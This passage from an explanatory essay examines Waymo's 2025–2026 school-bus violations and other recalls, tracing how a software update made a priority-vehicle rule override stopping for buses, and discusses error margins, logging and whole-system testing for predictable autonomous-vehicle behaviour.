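Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. The recall report shows how two sensible aims conflicted.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car stopped for a school bus can appear to be in its way. In some cases, the software classified the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

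The feature for priority vehicles had existed without causing this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as being in the way. Someone who had read both driving rules and watched the cars obey them before the release could have wrongly predicted the cars' behaviour after it, even though the rules had not changed.

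The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to about 8 km/h for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over not blocking other vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

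The violations continued after the update. According to Blad, the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, a count that began before the August release.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's first response was correct, and a perfect written rule about school buses would not have prevented the mistake.

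On 6 November 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It says that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo had finished the update. That could be true even if the update lowered the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period between the August release and the update. Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

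Other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved situations that are easy to describe but that the cars' designers had apparently not handled well. NHTSA warned that the cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, and reported that they could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed. Another recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view. A rule such as "follow the officer's signals" doesn't cover what to do when the car can't see the officer.

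Neither Uber nor Waymo published a complete set of rules for these cars, so the cases don't show how well people could have predicted the cars' behaviour from one. A complete set would have included the remote checks and the feature for priority vehicles, and a careful reader might have noticed that the feature could conflict with stopping for a school bus. But Waymo's engineers had access to the whole system, and they apparently found the conflict only after cars had started passing buses.

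The cases are also all failures, so they show little about how often the cars do what people expect. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If so, a prediction that the car will stop would nearly always be right.

### Margins, logs and whole-system tests

Engineers can make a known rule more useful for prediction by publishing the margin of error around each threshold. With independent errors of 1 m, a car with the 20 m rule will brake at a true gap of 23 m in only about one frame in 740, and will fail to brake at 17 m just as rarely. The engineers could therefore tell people that the car brakes below 17 m, doesn't brake above 23 m, and may do either in between. This rule is less precise, but people using it would make fewer wrong predictions.

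They can also use different thresholds for starting and stopping. Suppose the car starts braking when it measures a gap under 20 m and stops only when it measures one over 22 m. At a true gap of 20.5 m, the chance that it releases the brakes in any one frame falls from 69% to about 7%. Braking therefore lasts 15 frames on average instead of one or two. This makes the car's behaviour over the next second easier to predict, but only for an observer who knows whether it is already braking.

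A log of which rules applied in each frame would help people correct their predictions. Uber's car had recorded each classification and predicted path, which allowed the NTSB to trace how the system had discarded tracking history. A useful log would also include any overridden rules and what overrode them, any answer from a remote worker, and which part of the system gave the final command. Engineers could then compare software releases. If "don't block a priority vehicle" had overridden "stay stopped" in 2 of 10,000 school-bus stops before an update and in 40 of 10,000 after it, they would have good reason to investigate, even if no one had reported a violation.

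Logs can only show problems that have already occurred on the road or in a simulator. To find others before release, engineers need closed-loop tests of the whole system, including its safeguards, its remote workers' response times, and traffic that reacts to the car. A simulation in which hundreds of cars share a limited number of remote workers might have revealed the backlog in San Francisco, which a test of one car at one dark junction could not. Engineers also have to repeat these tests after each update, because the August release changed how the cars behaved around school buses although that was not its purpose.

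A car that passes many tests may still fail on rare occasions. If it stops correctly in all of 1,000 independent simulated encounters with school buses, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that meets 3,000 school buses a week would average nine violations a week. Tests also cover only the situations that someone thinks to include. A simulated junction with a police officer would not have revealed the fault behind the November recall unless something had also passed in front of the officer.
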